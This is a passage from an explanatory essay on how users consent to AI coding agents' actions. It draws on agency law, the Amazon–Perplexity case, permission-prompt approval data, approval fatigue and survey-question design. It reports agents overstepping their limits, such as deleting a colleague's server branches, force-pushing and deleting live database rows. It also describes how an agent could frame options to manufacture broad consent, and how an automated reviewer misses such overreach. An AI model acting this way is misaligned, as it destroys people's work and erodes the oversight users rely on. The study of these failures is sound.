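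Her position is worse if the dialog belongs to her own AI agent. The right in section 10 covers mistakes made with "the electronic agent of another person", but she made this one with software acting for her. The supplier received an ordinary order for ten boxes and had no way to see the slip. She could still rely on the general law of mistake, but a contract is usually harder to undo for one party's mistake when the other party neither caused it nor had reason to know of it. This difficulty is a good reason for an agent to show the user the final order before placing it, even where the law does not require it.

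UETA would not help the programmer much either. It governs electronic records and signatures in transactions between parties, and deleting branches on a team's server is not such a transaction. Even where section 10 applies, it cancels the legal effect of a mistake but cannot restore deleted work.

An AI agent may also click "I agree" on a website on the user's behalf. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar problem involving a person in *Knapke v. PeopleConnect*, where a client's lawyer had accepted a website's terms while investigating her claim. Jenner & Block, the law firm that represented the website, reports in *Ninth Circuit Rules in Favor of Client PeopleConnect* that the court sent the case back so that the parties could gather facts about agency, the body of law on when one person's acts bind another. Software is not a legal agent in that sense, but under UETA's commentary, what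 an electronic agent does counts as the act of the person using it. A user who sends an agent to a website may therefore find it hard to disown the terms it accepted.

### Permission from the user and permission from the website

Even a user's clear and valid permission might not be enough if the agent works on someone else's system. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, tests this. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, relying partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation.

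An earlier ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favoured Amazon's position. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke another company's access even where users have voluntarily shared their login details, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. In her order, quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, she treated the user's permission as no substitute for Amazon's, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had access "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

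The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Perplexity's AI shopping assistant on 4 August 2026, in the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents can lawfully access online platforms for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's own computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity probably had not. The result could be different if an AI company exercised more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly.

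The court decided that Perplexity was probably not the one accessing Amazon, so it did not rule on whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the opinion is limited to anti-hacking law and that a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them instead. A person who tells an agent to shop for them could therefore be taking on more legal responsibility than they realise.

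Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then shifted towards contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, just after it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Muse's users saw a popup stating that access by an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon is thus relying on its customers' earlier agreement to limit what they can now permit an agent to do. If a customer disputed that agreement, a court would have to examine what notice Amazon's own screens gave and whether the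 customer assented.

At a 20 November hearing in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the activities of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

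None of these rulings from 2025 and 2026 decides whether selecting an option in an agent's own prompt authorises what the agent does next. The contract cases concerned websites' terms, and the August ruling concerned who had accessed Amazon, not how clearly users had approved each purchase. The Ninth Circuit observed that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for what AI agents do.

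## How carefully do people review what they approve?

American courts ask what a reasonably prudent user would have noticed on a screen, and Dougherty's evidential account concerns how strongly a click supports the view that the person meant to permit an act. How people treat prompts in practice is relevant to both. "Yes" is good evidence of what users wanted if most of them read what they approve, but much weaker evidence if most press it to close the dialog, even though the harness runs the command in both cases.

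Most of the figures for AI agents come from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of the switch to auto mode.

### Approvals, rejections and saved rules

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code (an earlier post gave 93%) but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic concludes that many users click through prompts by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

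The gap between 3% and 39% is a poor measure of how much more carefully people read plans than commands. A plan has several steps, any of which may be wrong, and "No, keep planning" is the ordinary way to ask for a revision, whereas refusing a command can stop the work. But plans also give the user more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. Written plans and previews of file changes give the most. A user who can spot a bad step in a plan may not be able to spot a problem in a long shell command.

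Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that allows shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which run whatever program they receive. Permission to run Python is therefore in practice permission to do almost anything. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

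In addition, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Clicking "don't ask again" removes prompts for commands the user considers routine, and skipping the checks removes all prompts. The remaining prompts should therefore involve less familiar commands and more cautious users than a random sample of agent actions would, yet users still approve 97% of them.

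Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code and restores it when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic's examples of such rules do not include `git *`, so in the branch case that rule might still allow the deletions before the automated reviewer checked them.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If 1% of proposed actions were dangerous, a user who read every prompt and refused exactly the dangerous ones would still approve 99%. Testing whether people notice bad commands requires including some among the prompts they review.

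Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did no harm. Anthropic then had its automated reviewer assess the same commands.

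The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked it in 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
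| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the reviewer had both been able to veto commands, they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed, where their refusals would have been most useful. Some commands may have looked less alarming than others to both people and software.

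Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention over many similar prompts is called approval fatigue, and the study is some of the most direct evidence of it in people supervising agents.

However, fatigue explains only part of the result, since about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline either. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the swapped prompt at random, so the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

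### How much an approval reveals

These rates allow a rough calculation of what someone can learn from a click. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe actions and, as Anthropic's testers did, 86.4% of the dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposed actions | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Approved | 86.4 | 9,603 | about 0.9% |
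| Refused | 13.6 | 297 | about 4.4% |

An approval therefore lowers the chance that an action is dangerous from 1% to only about 0.9%, while a refusal raises it to about 4.4%. The 1% is an assumption, but at any starting level, an approval cuts the odds of danger by about 11% and a refusal multiplies them by about 4.5.

The calculation is only illustrative because the two approval rates come from different populations. The 97% comes from Claude Code users doing their ordinary work, and the 86.4% comes from paid testers in an artificial environment. The 97% also covers all prompts, not just safe ones, but this hardly matters if dangerous commands are rare.

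Approvals look even less informative late in a session. If people approve 95% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and still approve 97% of safe ones, an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.98%. A refusal raises it only to about 1.7%.

A developer may knowingly approve a risky command, so approving one does not in itself show a lack of consent. But a tester who approves a clearly dangerous command during a coding exercise has probably not taken it in, and Faden and Beauchamp would not call that an autonomous authorisation. If people answer almost every prompt the same way, whatever it proposes, their answer is weak evidence of what they thought of any particular proposal.

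A refusal is more informative than an approval because users usually approve, but it does not show that the action was dangerous. In the example, 297 of roughly 311 refusals are of safe actions, which the user may have turned down because the command was unnecessary or the agent was working on the wrong file.

### Limits of the tester study

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the study favoured the change. This is a reason to look closely at the choices behind the counts, though it doesn't make them wrong. Anthropic's post does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was or how closely the commands resembled those the reviewer was built to block.

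The testers also had little to lose. Someone who approves a destructive command in a vendor's test environment may reasonably assume that nothing important is at risk, and may want to finish the task and get paid. A developer whose own unreleased work is in the folder has more reason to read the command before approving it. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction.

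A comparison based only on dangerous commands also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But Anthropic had earlier tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

That earlier test also included 52 harder cases that Anthropic had collected, all real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user authorised. The reviewer missed 17% of them. Employees had refused some of the 52, so people do sometimes catch these mistakes. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers).

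Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. All the sessions had been flagged for review by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of manual approval sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Unlike the tester study, this comparison used real projects, but users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

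In the manual sessions, the user had presumably approved the harmful action or saved a rule that allowed it. Anthropic still graded the action as something the user had not explicitly asked for, which suggests that it does not regard an approval as equivalent to a request.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives some independent support for the general finding. It describes an experiment in which a simulated agent took actions beyond the user's request. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?*, most of the rules that the 113 participants wrote in advance told the agent to ask, and most of the overreach that got through had been approved by a person when the agent asked.

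Developers working on their own projects may well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the rate would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion much. If people refused half of all dangerous commands, an approval in the example above would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.5%.

### What software practitioners report

*Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study, is based on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third check which file the request names, and a quarter concentrate on the command or the title.

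Practitioners also said they pay more attention when the risk is higher. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, and 23.4% would never let it delete files. This is a sensible use of limited attention, provided people can recognise a risky request at a glance.

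Several interviewees described how their attention to permission requests wears down. One said that reading and deciding on each request "really is exhausting". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to save time. A third had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think this figure is probably an underestimate.

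Deadlines have a similar effect. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. The researchers therefore warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure, and that a system should not treat it as a lasting preference. This is a good argument against letting an agent stop asking for approval because its user has repeatedly said yes.

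Survey respondents reported more careful review than the testers showed in the experiment. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, and most said they look harder at the kind of command that Anthropic's testers approved. This may be because the two groups differ. The survey recruited through professional contacts and online communities, more than half of its respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part. Practitioners who care about their own code could also be more careful than paid testers, and 30.8% of respondents said they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

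People may also overestimate how well they check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect, which caused no obvious failure. The researchers recorded participants' eye movements, physiological signals, actions and statements. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and some had seen evidence of the defect and misread it. The study concerns finished work rather than permission prompts, but it gives a reason to doubt that people who feel they checked carefully have caught the problem.

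### When reading the prompt is not enough

Even an attentive user may be unable to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. (A few reports fell into both groups.)

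One of these prompts was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step. The command runs whatever the file `setup.py` contains, and the prompt didn't indicate what that was. Even a user who read every character would have known almost nothing about what they were permitting. Under the five elements of informed consent, this was a failure of disclosure.

In other cases, a command is harmful only because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that agents add this problem to the familiar ones with permission dialogs, because the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and, ten steps later, post a summary of it on a public page. The prompt for the post would show only the posting, so the user would have to remember that the agent had read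 the file.

The branch case combines both problems. Suppose the programmer had never saved the `git *` rule, and a permission prompt had shown a long command listing 23 branch names. The command might have included an abbreviated form of the server's name, but it wouldn't have shown that the six branches were a colleague's work. A careful reader might have noticed that the command would delete branches on the server, but would have needed to know the team's branches to tell whose they were.

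### Earlier research on dialogs and permissions

Research on careless consent predates AI agents. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) report a field experiment that tested twelve versions of a consent dialog, varied in three ways, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the request was polite or the button wording suggested that the decision was voluntary. The more a dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement (the long set of terms people must accept before using a program), the more readily they accepted it without thinking.

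Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that such agreements had trained people to accept any dialog blocking their way. *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, an article by the usability research firm MeasuringU, cites a related finding that more than half of users spent less than eight seconds on a notice too long to read in that time. It adds that people have little reason to read terms when the only alternative to accepting them is not using the software. Refusing an agent's permission prompt is more meaningful, since the user can redirect the agent. But the prompt also blocks the work until the user answers, so the habit of accepting may carry over.

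Two years later, *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, examined whether people paid attention to phone permissions. At the time, a final screen before installation listed everything an app could do, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a coffee shop. They told the coffee shop group only that the study was about how people choose apps, and asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones.

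In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions during their last installation. In the observed group, 4 of the 24 people the researchers could classify (17%) looked at them. Ten knew that the screen listed permissions but did not look, and ten did not know the list existed. Three people said, without being asked, that they used to look but had stopped. The researchers thought this might be warning fatigue, since about 90% of apps displayed such a list. Unlike in the agent studies, the self-reported rate matched the rate observed in a separate group, so self-reports are not always inflated.

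Few survey respondents understood what they were agreeing to. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions about what randomly chosen permissions allowed, only 8 got them all right. The average score was 21%, and people who said they looked at permissions averaged about 30%. Many answers were partly correct, though, because people had a rough idea of the permission but were wrong about its scope.

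One of these mistakes came from the layout. A permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Of the 83 people who saw it, 30 correctly said that it allowed calls, but 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. Users seem to have judged what the permission covered by the most prominent text. When an agent asks a multiple-choice question, a user could likewise read the label "Delete merged branches" and skip a description that mentions the server.

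Felt and colleagues did not consider the permission system a complete failure. In the group they observed, 20% could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. They also found that 20% were aware of permissions and understood them reasonably well, and suggested that these people could warn others through app reviews. Someone supervising an agent mostly lacks that protection, because they are usually the only person to see a particular command before it runs.

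Later work on websites found that the arrangement of choices also has a large effect. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested different cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German online shop over four months. When no boxes were ticked in advance, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed every kind of cookie. An agent's "(Recommended)" tag is a weaker nudge than a pre-ticked box, but the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring what people want from a popular default.

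### Habituation to warnings

Psychologists call it "habituation" when a person's response to something weakens with repetition. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment that closely resembles Anthropic's. Participants answered the same pop-up dialog repeatedly until they were used to its contents. The researchers then changed the text in one field and measured whether people noticed.

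BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications* describes a later, longer field study in which participants installed and evaluated three apps a day for 15 days. Some of the warnings listed alarming permissions, such as selling the user's browsing data. According to Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), by the end, people who always saw the same design heeded the warnings 55% of the time, compared with 76% for people who saw designs that kept changing.

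Those participants had seen about 45 warnings by then. After a similar number of prompts, 50, Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that repetition alone does not explain the testers' result. The app warnings described risks in plain words, and participants could easily choose another app, whereas a shell command takes some skill to interpret and refusing it interrupts the task.

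Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) found that people who become used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings. An agent's questions about colours or file names could therefore make its user less attentive when it asks to delete something, especially since Claude Code's different prompts can look alike.

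Each approval prompt uses up some of the user's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards for the same coding agent, and the one with more human review gives a worse result. The first asks the user to review five actions, and the user reads each of them. The second asks about every routine step, and by the three-hundredth approval the user is clicking out of habit and approves a malicious action.

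Companies are already reducing the number of prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report that the company's coding agent, Codex, stops for human approval about 200 times less often with an automated reviewer than in manual mode. If the remaining prompts are about unusual actions, users may read them more closely, and their approvals could become better evidence of what they want. We can't tell from the figures for Anthropic's testers whether this would happen, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

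Users can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in a study of millions of interactions, experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. These users may be watching the work as a whole rather than each request. That can catch an agent that drifts from its task over twenty minutes, but it offers little protection against a deletion that finishes in a second.

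## How does picking an option differ from giving an instruction in words?

When users approve nearly every permission prompt they see, one more approval is weak evidence of what they want. A choice among several real alternatives or a typed instruction can be stronger evidence, because the user could easily have answered differently. But a programmer who picks "Delete merged branches (Recommended)" is choosing among answers that the agent thought of, while one who types "delete the merged ones, but only mine" has thought of both the action and its limit.

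The two ways of answering differ on five points:

| | Picking an option | Typing an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the wording | The agent | The user |
| How precise the scope is | As precise as the agent's label and description | As precise as the user makes it, which is often not very |
| How much thought it takes | Enough to recognise an acceptable answer | Enough to come up with one |
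| What can go unsaid | Whatever the agent left off the list | Whatever the user took for granted |
| How it goes wrong | The user misreads the agent | The agent misreads the user |

### How a list changes the answer

Survey researchers have spent decades studying the difference between closed questions, which come with a list of answers, and open questions, which people answer in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election that asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Of those who heard five issues to choose from, 58% picked the economy, compared with 35% of those who had to name an issue themselves. People who heard the list could also name something else, but only 8% did, whereas 43% of answers to the open question were not on the list.

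Even if everyone who would have named the economy unprompted also picked it from the list, about two in five of those who picked it would not have named it on their own.

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, review an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser with even larger differences. It asked people what they most wanted in a job:

| Answer | Picked from the list | Volunteered |
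|---|---|---|
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Something not on the list | about 1% | nearly 60% |

The categories don't match perfectly because the researchers had to sort the volunteered answers into groups (the nearest group to "accomplishment" was "stimulating work"). Schuman and Presser also suspected that their list was bad, so they wrote a new one based on the volunteered answers. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the two formats still gave different results. An agent usually has to write its list of at most four options without testing and revising it.

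Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, concludes that people generally pick from the list even when it leaves out their best answer. In the branch case, a programmer who wanted to delete only their own merged branches might well have picked "Delete merged branches" because it was the closest option. Their selection would then show that they preferred it to the other two options, but not that they wanted everything it covered.

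The format matters less for people with firm views. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* describes a poll of likely voters in which the economy came first whether people named issues themselves or rated a list of nine. Foreign policy came third when people named issues themselves but seventh when they rated the list. Similarly, a programmer who has already decided what to do with old branches will probably give the same answer either way, while one who has never thought about it is more likely to depend on the list.

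Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that answers chosen from a list are sometimes more valid than open ones, though Krosnick cites older studies that favour open questions. A list can remind people of things they care about but would not have mentioned. In an example from Tzolov, a user asks only which EU country to visit next. The agent then asks about interests, season and budget. The user answers the first two questions by typing "1,2" and "3", which adds history, nature and an autumn trip to the request. In the branch case, the option "Only list them" might likewise have reminded the programmer that they could look before deleting anything.

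The survey figures are only a rough guide to how people answer agents. A programmer has more reason to correct a poor list of options than someone answering an opinion poll, because the programmer has to deal with the result. But pollsters try not to favour an answer, while an agent may openly recommend one.

### How wording, order and recommendations steer a choice

Whoever writes the options decides which consequences to mention. In January 2003, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68% were in favour and 25% opposed. When Pew added to the question that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% were in favour and 48% opposed. The branch option mentioned only the reassuring fact that the changes were already in the main version. The same programmer might have chosen differently if it had mentioned the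 server and the colleague.

How broadly the writer describes an alternative also affects how many people choose it. In 2002, Pew asked Americans which of two areas deserved more of President Bush's attention, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. "Only list them" may sound like giving up on the task. "Show me the list, then delete what I approve" would have offered the same caution more attractively.

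Pew advises that the options cover every reasonable answer without overlapping, and that each question ask about only one thing. The branch question breaks all three rules. A merged branch can also be more than 90 days old, so two of the options overlap. No option limits the deletions to the programmer's own machine. Each "Delete" option combines two decisions, one about local branches and one about branches on the server.

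The order of the options seems to matter less. Kalton and Schuman describe a slight tendency to favour the top of the list in written surveys. In four experiments where interviewers read the options aloud, putting an answer first raised its share by only about 2 percentage points. Pew shuffles many of its lists so that no answer benefits from its position. Shuffling would not protect an individual user, because an agent usually asks one person a question once. But it would let a developer measure across many users how often people pick the first option because it is first.

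Order can matter much more when a question leads people through a series of steps. Kalton and Schuman describe two versions of a question about family income. One asked whether it was more than $5,000, then more than $7,500, and so on until the person answered no. The other started at $25,000 and worked down until the person answered yes. The share reporting at least $15,000 was 37.5% in the rising version and 63.7% in the falling one. People may have wanted to end the questioning early, which would lower the reported incomes in the rising version and raise them in the falling one. An agent that asked "Delete branches older than a year? Six months? 90 days?" might end up with a different cut-off from one that asked in reverse.

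Earlier questions can influence later ones too. In a December 2008 Pew poll, 88% of people who had just been asked about Bush's performance were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who hadn't. If the first question in an agent's dialog is "How thorough should the clean-up be?" and the user picks "Very thorough", deleting branches may seem like the consistent answer to the next question.

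None of these experiments attached a recommendation to an answer, so they don't show how strongly "(Recommended)" steers people. The German cookie study doesn't settle this question either, because a user who sees the tag must still press a key. The tag may also be useful, since an agent that has just examined the project may have more information about its branches than the user remembers.

A developer could measure the tag's effect by moving it at random between options the agent rates about equally. If people mostly picked whichever option had the tag, their choices would be good evidence that they were leaving the decision to the agent, but poor evidence that they had considered the particular deletions.

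### How much thought each answer takes

Picking from a list is easier and quicker than composing an answer. People skip open survey questions more often than closed ones, both online and by phone, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. But the extra effort of typing an instruction doesn't necessarily mean the person has thought about it more carefully. A programmer could type a stock phrase like "clean up old branches" in two seconds without having any particular branch in mind.

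People can easily pick an option without knowing much about it. Kalton and Schuman describe two surveys that asked for views on proposed laws that few people, if any, would have heard of. About 30% gave an opinion anyway, but only 10% or less did so when "no opinion" was explicitly listed as an answer. This suggests that agents could improve their questions by adding an option such as "I'm not sure, explain first". Users can already type this in Claude Code, but pressing a number is easier, and those who are unsure may be the least inclined to write a reply.

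A list of alternatives has one advantage over a yes-or-no prompt, because some people tend to agree with whatever is proposed. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and asked another group whether they agreed with the reverse. In the first group, 59.6% agreed. If people had responded only to the content, about the same share of the second group should have disagreed, but only 43.2% did. Pew therefore prefers to let people choose between two statements. People with this tendency can say yes to the single proposal in a permission prompt, but a multiple-choice question has no "yes" to press. A tired user can still press 1 every time, though the other answers are also real proposals.

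Longer questions can also help people think. In experiments by Charles Cannell and colleagues, which Kalton and Schuman review, interviewers asked about health problems using either a short question or a longer one that added only redundant words. People reported more health problems when asked the longer question. The researchers suggested that the repetition helped people understand the question, gave them time to think and made the question seem more important. Designers of agents usually try to make answering fast, which suits a question about colours better than one about deleting work.

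### What an "Other" field repairs

The "Other" field in Claude Code's dialog gives the user back some control over the wording. In applications that other companies build on the same software, Anthropic leaves it to the developer to display this field. Without it, a user who dislikes all the options has to choose the least bad one or abandon the question.

The "Other" field works well mainly for users who notice that their answer is missing. In Pew's 2008 poll, people could volunteer an issue that was not on the list, but very few did. If a user leaves "Other" empty, an agent should not conclude that its list was complete. The field also can't supply facts that the user lacks. A programmer who doesn't realise that the agent is about to touch the server has no reason to type "not the server".

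Software can also lose what the user typed. Anthropic's guide includes a sample program, in Python and TypeScript, that accepts either an option number or free text. Suppose a user types "1, but only on my machine". The Python version can't read the whole reply as numbers, so it passes the full sentence to the model. The TypeScript version splits the reply at the comma, keeps the 1 and discards the rest. The model then receives only option 1's label, "Delete merged branches (Recommended)", without the limit the user stated. This is sample code, not the dialog in Claude Code, but developers often copy sample code.

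### How agents misread typed instructions

When a user types an instruction, they know what they mean and the agent has to work it out. Anthropic published several real cases in which its agents got this wrong. In one, which resembles the branch case, the instruction "clean up old branches" left both the action and the targets unclear. In another, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The action was clear enough, but the agent guessed the target, and the job could have belonged to someone else.

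A short list would have helped in the second case. If the agent had shown the names and owners of three running jobs and asked which to cancel, the user's selection would have identified the job more precisely than their words did, because people often don't remember exact names that software can look up. Typing is better for stating purposes and limits the agent could not have guessed, such as "leave anything Priya is still working on".

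Anthropic's automated reviewer judges whether a user's instruction covers what an agent is about to do. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, one user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes for colleagues to review). The reviewer treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. In other cases, it gave too much weight to the user's earlier approval of something similar.

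The user had given these signs of consent, but for something narrower, so on Dougherty's evidential account they probably did not cover the riskier act. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

The reviewer's first check was quick, with instructions to block if in doubt, and missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions. A second check reasoned about whatever the first had flagged before deciding whether to block it. This cut false alarms on ordinary work from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the misses to 17%, so the first check had flagged most of the actions that were eventually missed. The second check may have had more opportunity to connect these actions with something the user had said, but its less cautious instructions could also explain the difference. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together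 could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic's results don't separate typed instructions from selections, so they don't show which kind of consent the reviewer more often interprets too broadly. But the reviewer's design gives a reason to treat selections carefully. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those could include an argument that the user had "implicitly approved" an action. A version that Anthropic tested with only the tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested, so the reviewer evidently needs the user's words to recognise what they asked for.

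When a user picks an option, they select words that the agent wrote. If a reviewer treated those words as the user's own, the agent's framing would become evidence of what the user wanted. An agent could write a broad option, have the user pick it, and then claim permission for everything it covers. In contract law, where a similar problem arises, courts may interpret unclear wording against the party that drafted it. Under the same rule, "Delete merged branches" would cover only local branches unless the agent had mentioned those on the server.

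### Asking questions that produce clearer answers

An agent can avoid some of these problems by clarifying its questions. Survey interviewers traditionally read each question exactly as written and refuse to explain it, so that everyone answers the same question. Krosnick reports a study by Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad in which people's reports became substantially more accurate when interviewers could clarify the questions and answers. An agent's dialog that only lets the user pick an option is closer to the traditional interview. Letting the user ask "Does that include the server?" before answering would make it more like a conversation.

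Adding a definition may not be enough. Officials who checked the 1966 sample census of England and Wales found that about one in six householders had given the wrong number of rooms. According to Kalton and Schuman, this was mainly because people had their own idea of what counted as a room and ignored the detailed official definition. A programmer may likewise have their own idea of "old branches" and skip the description that defines them differently. The agent could avoid this by showing the branches themselves.

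Survey researchers sometimes ask an open question first and then build a list from the most common answers. An agent could do something similar with one user by asking "What do you want to keep?", searching the project for whatever fits the purpose the user describes, and then offering specific options by name. This takes two exchanges instead of one, which is worthwhile before an irreversible deletion but tiresome for routine choices.

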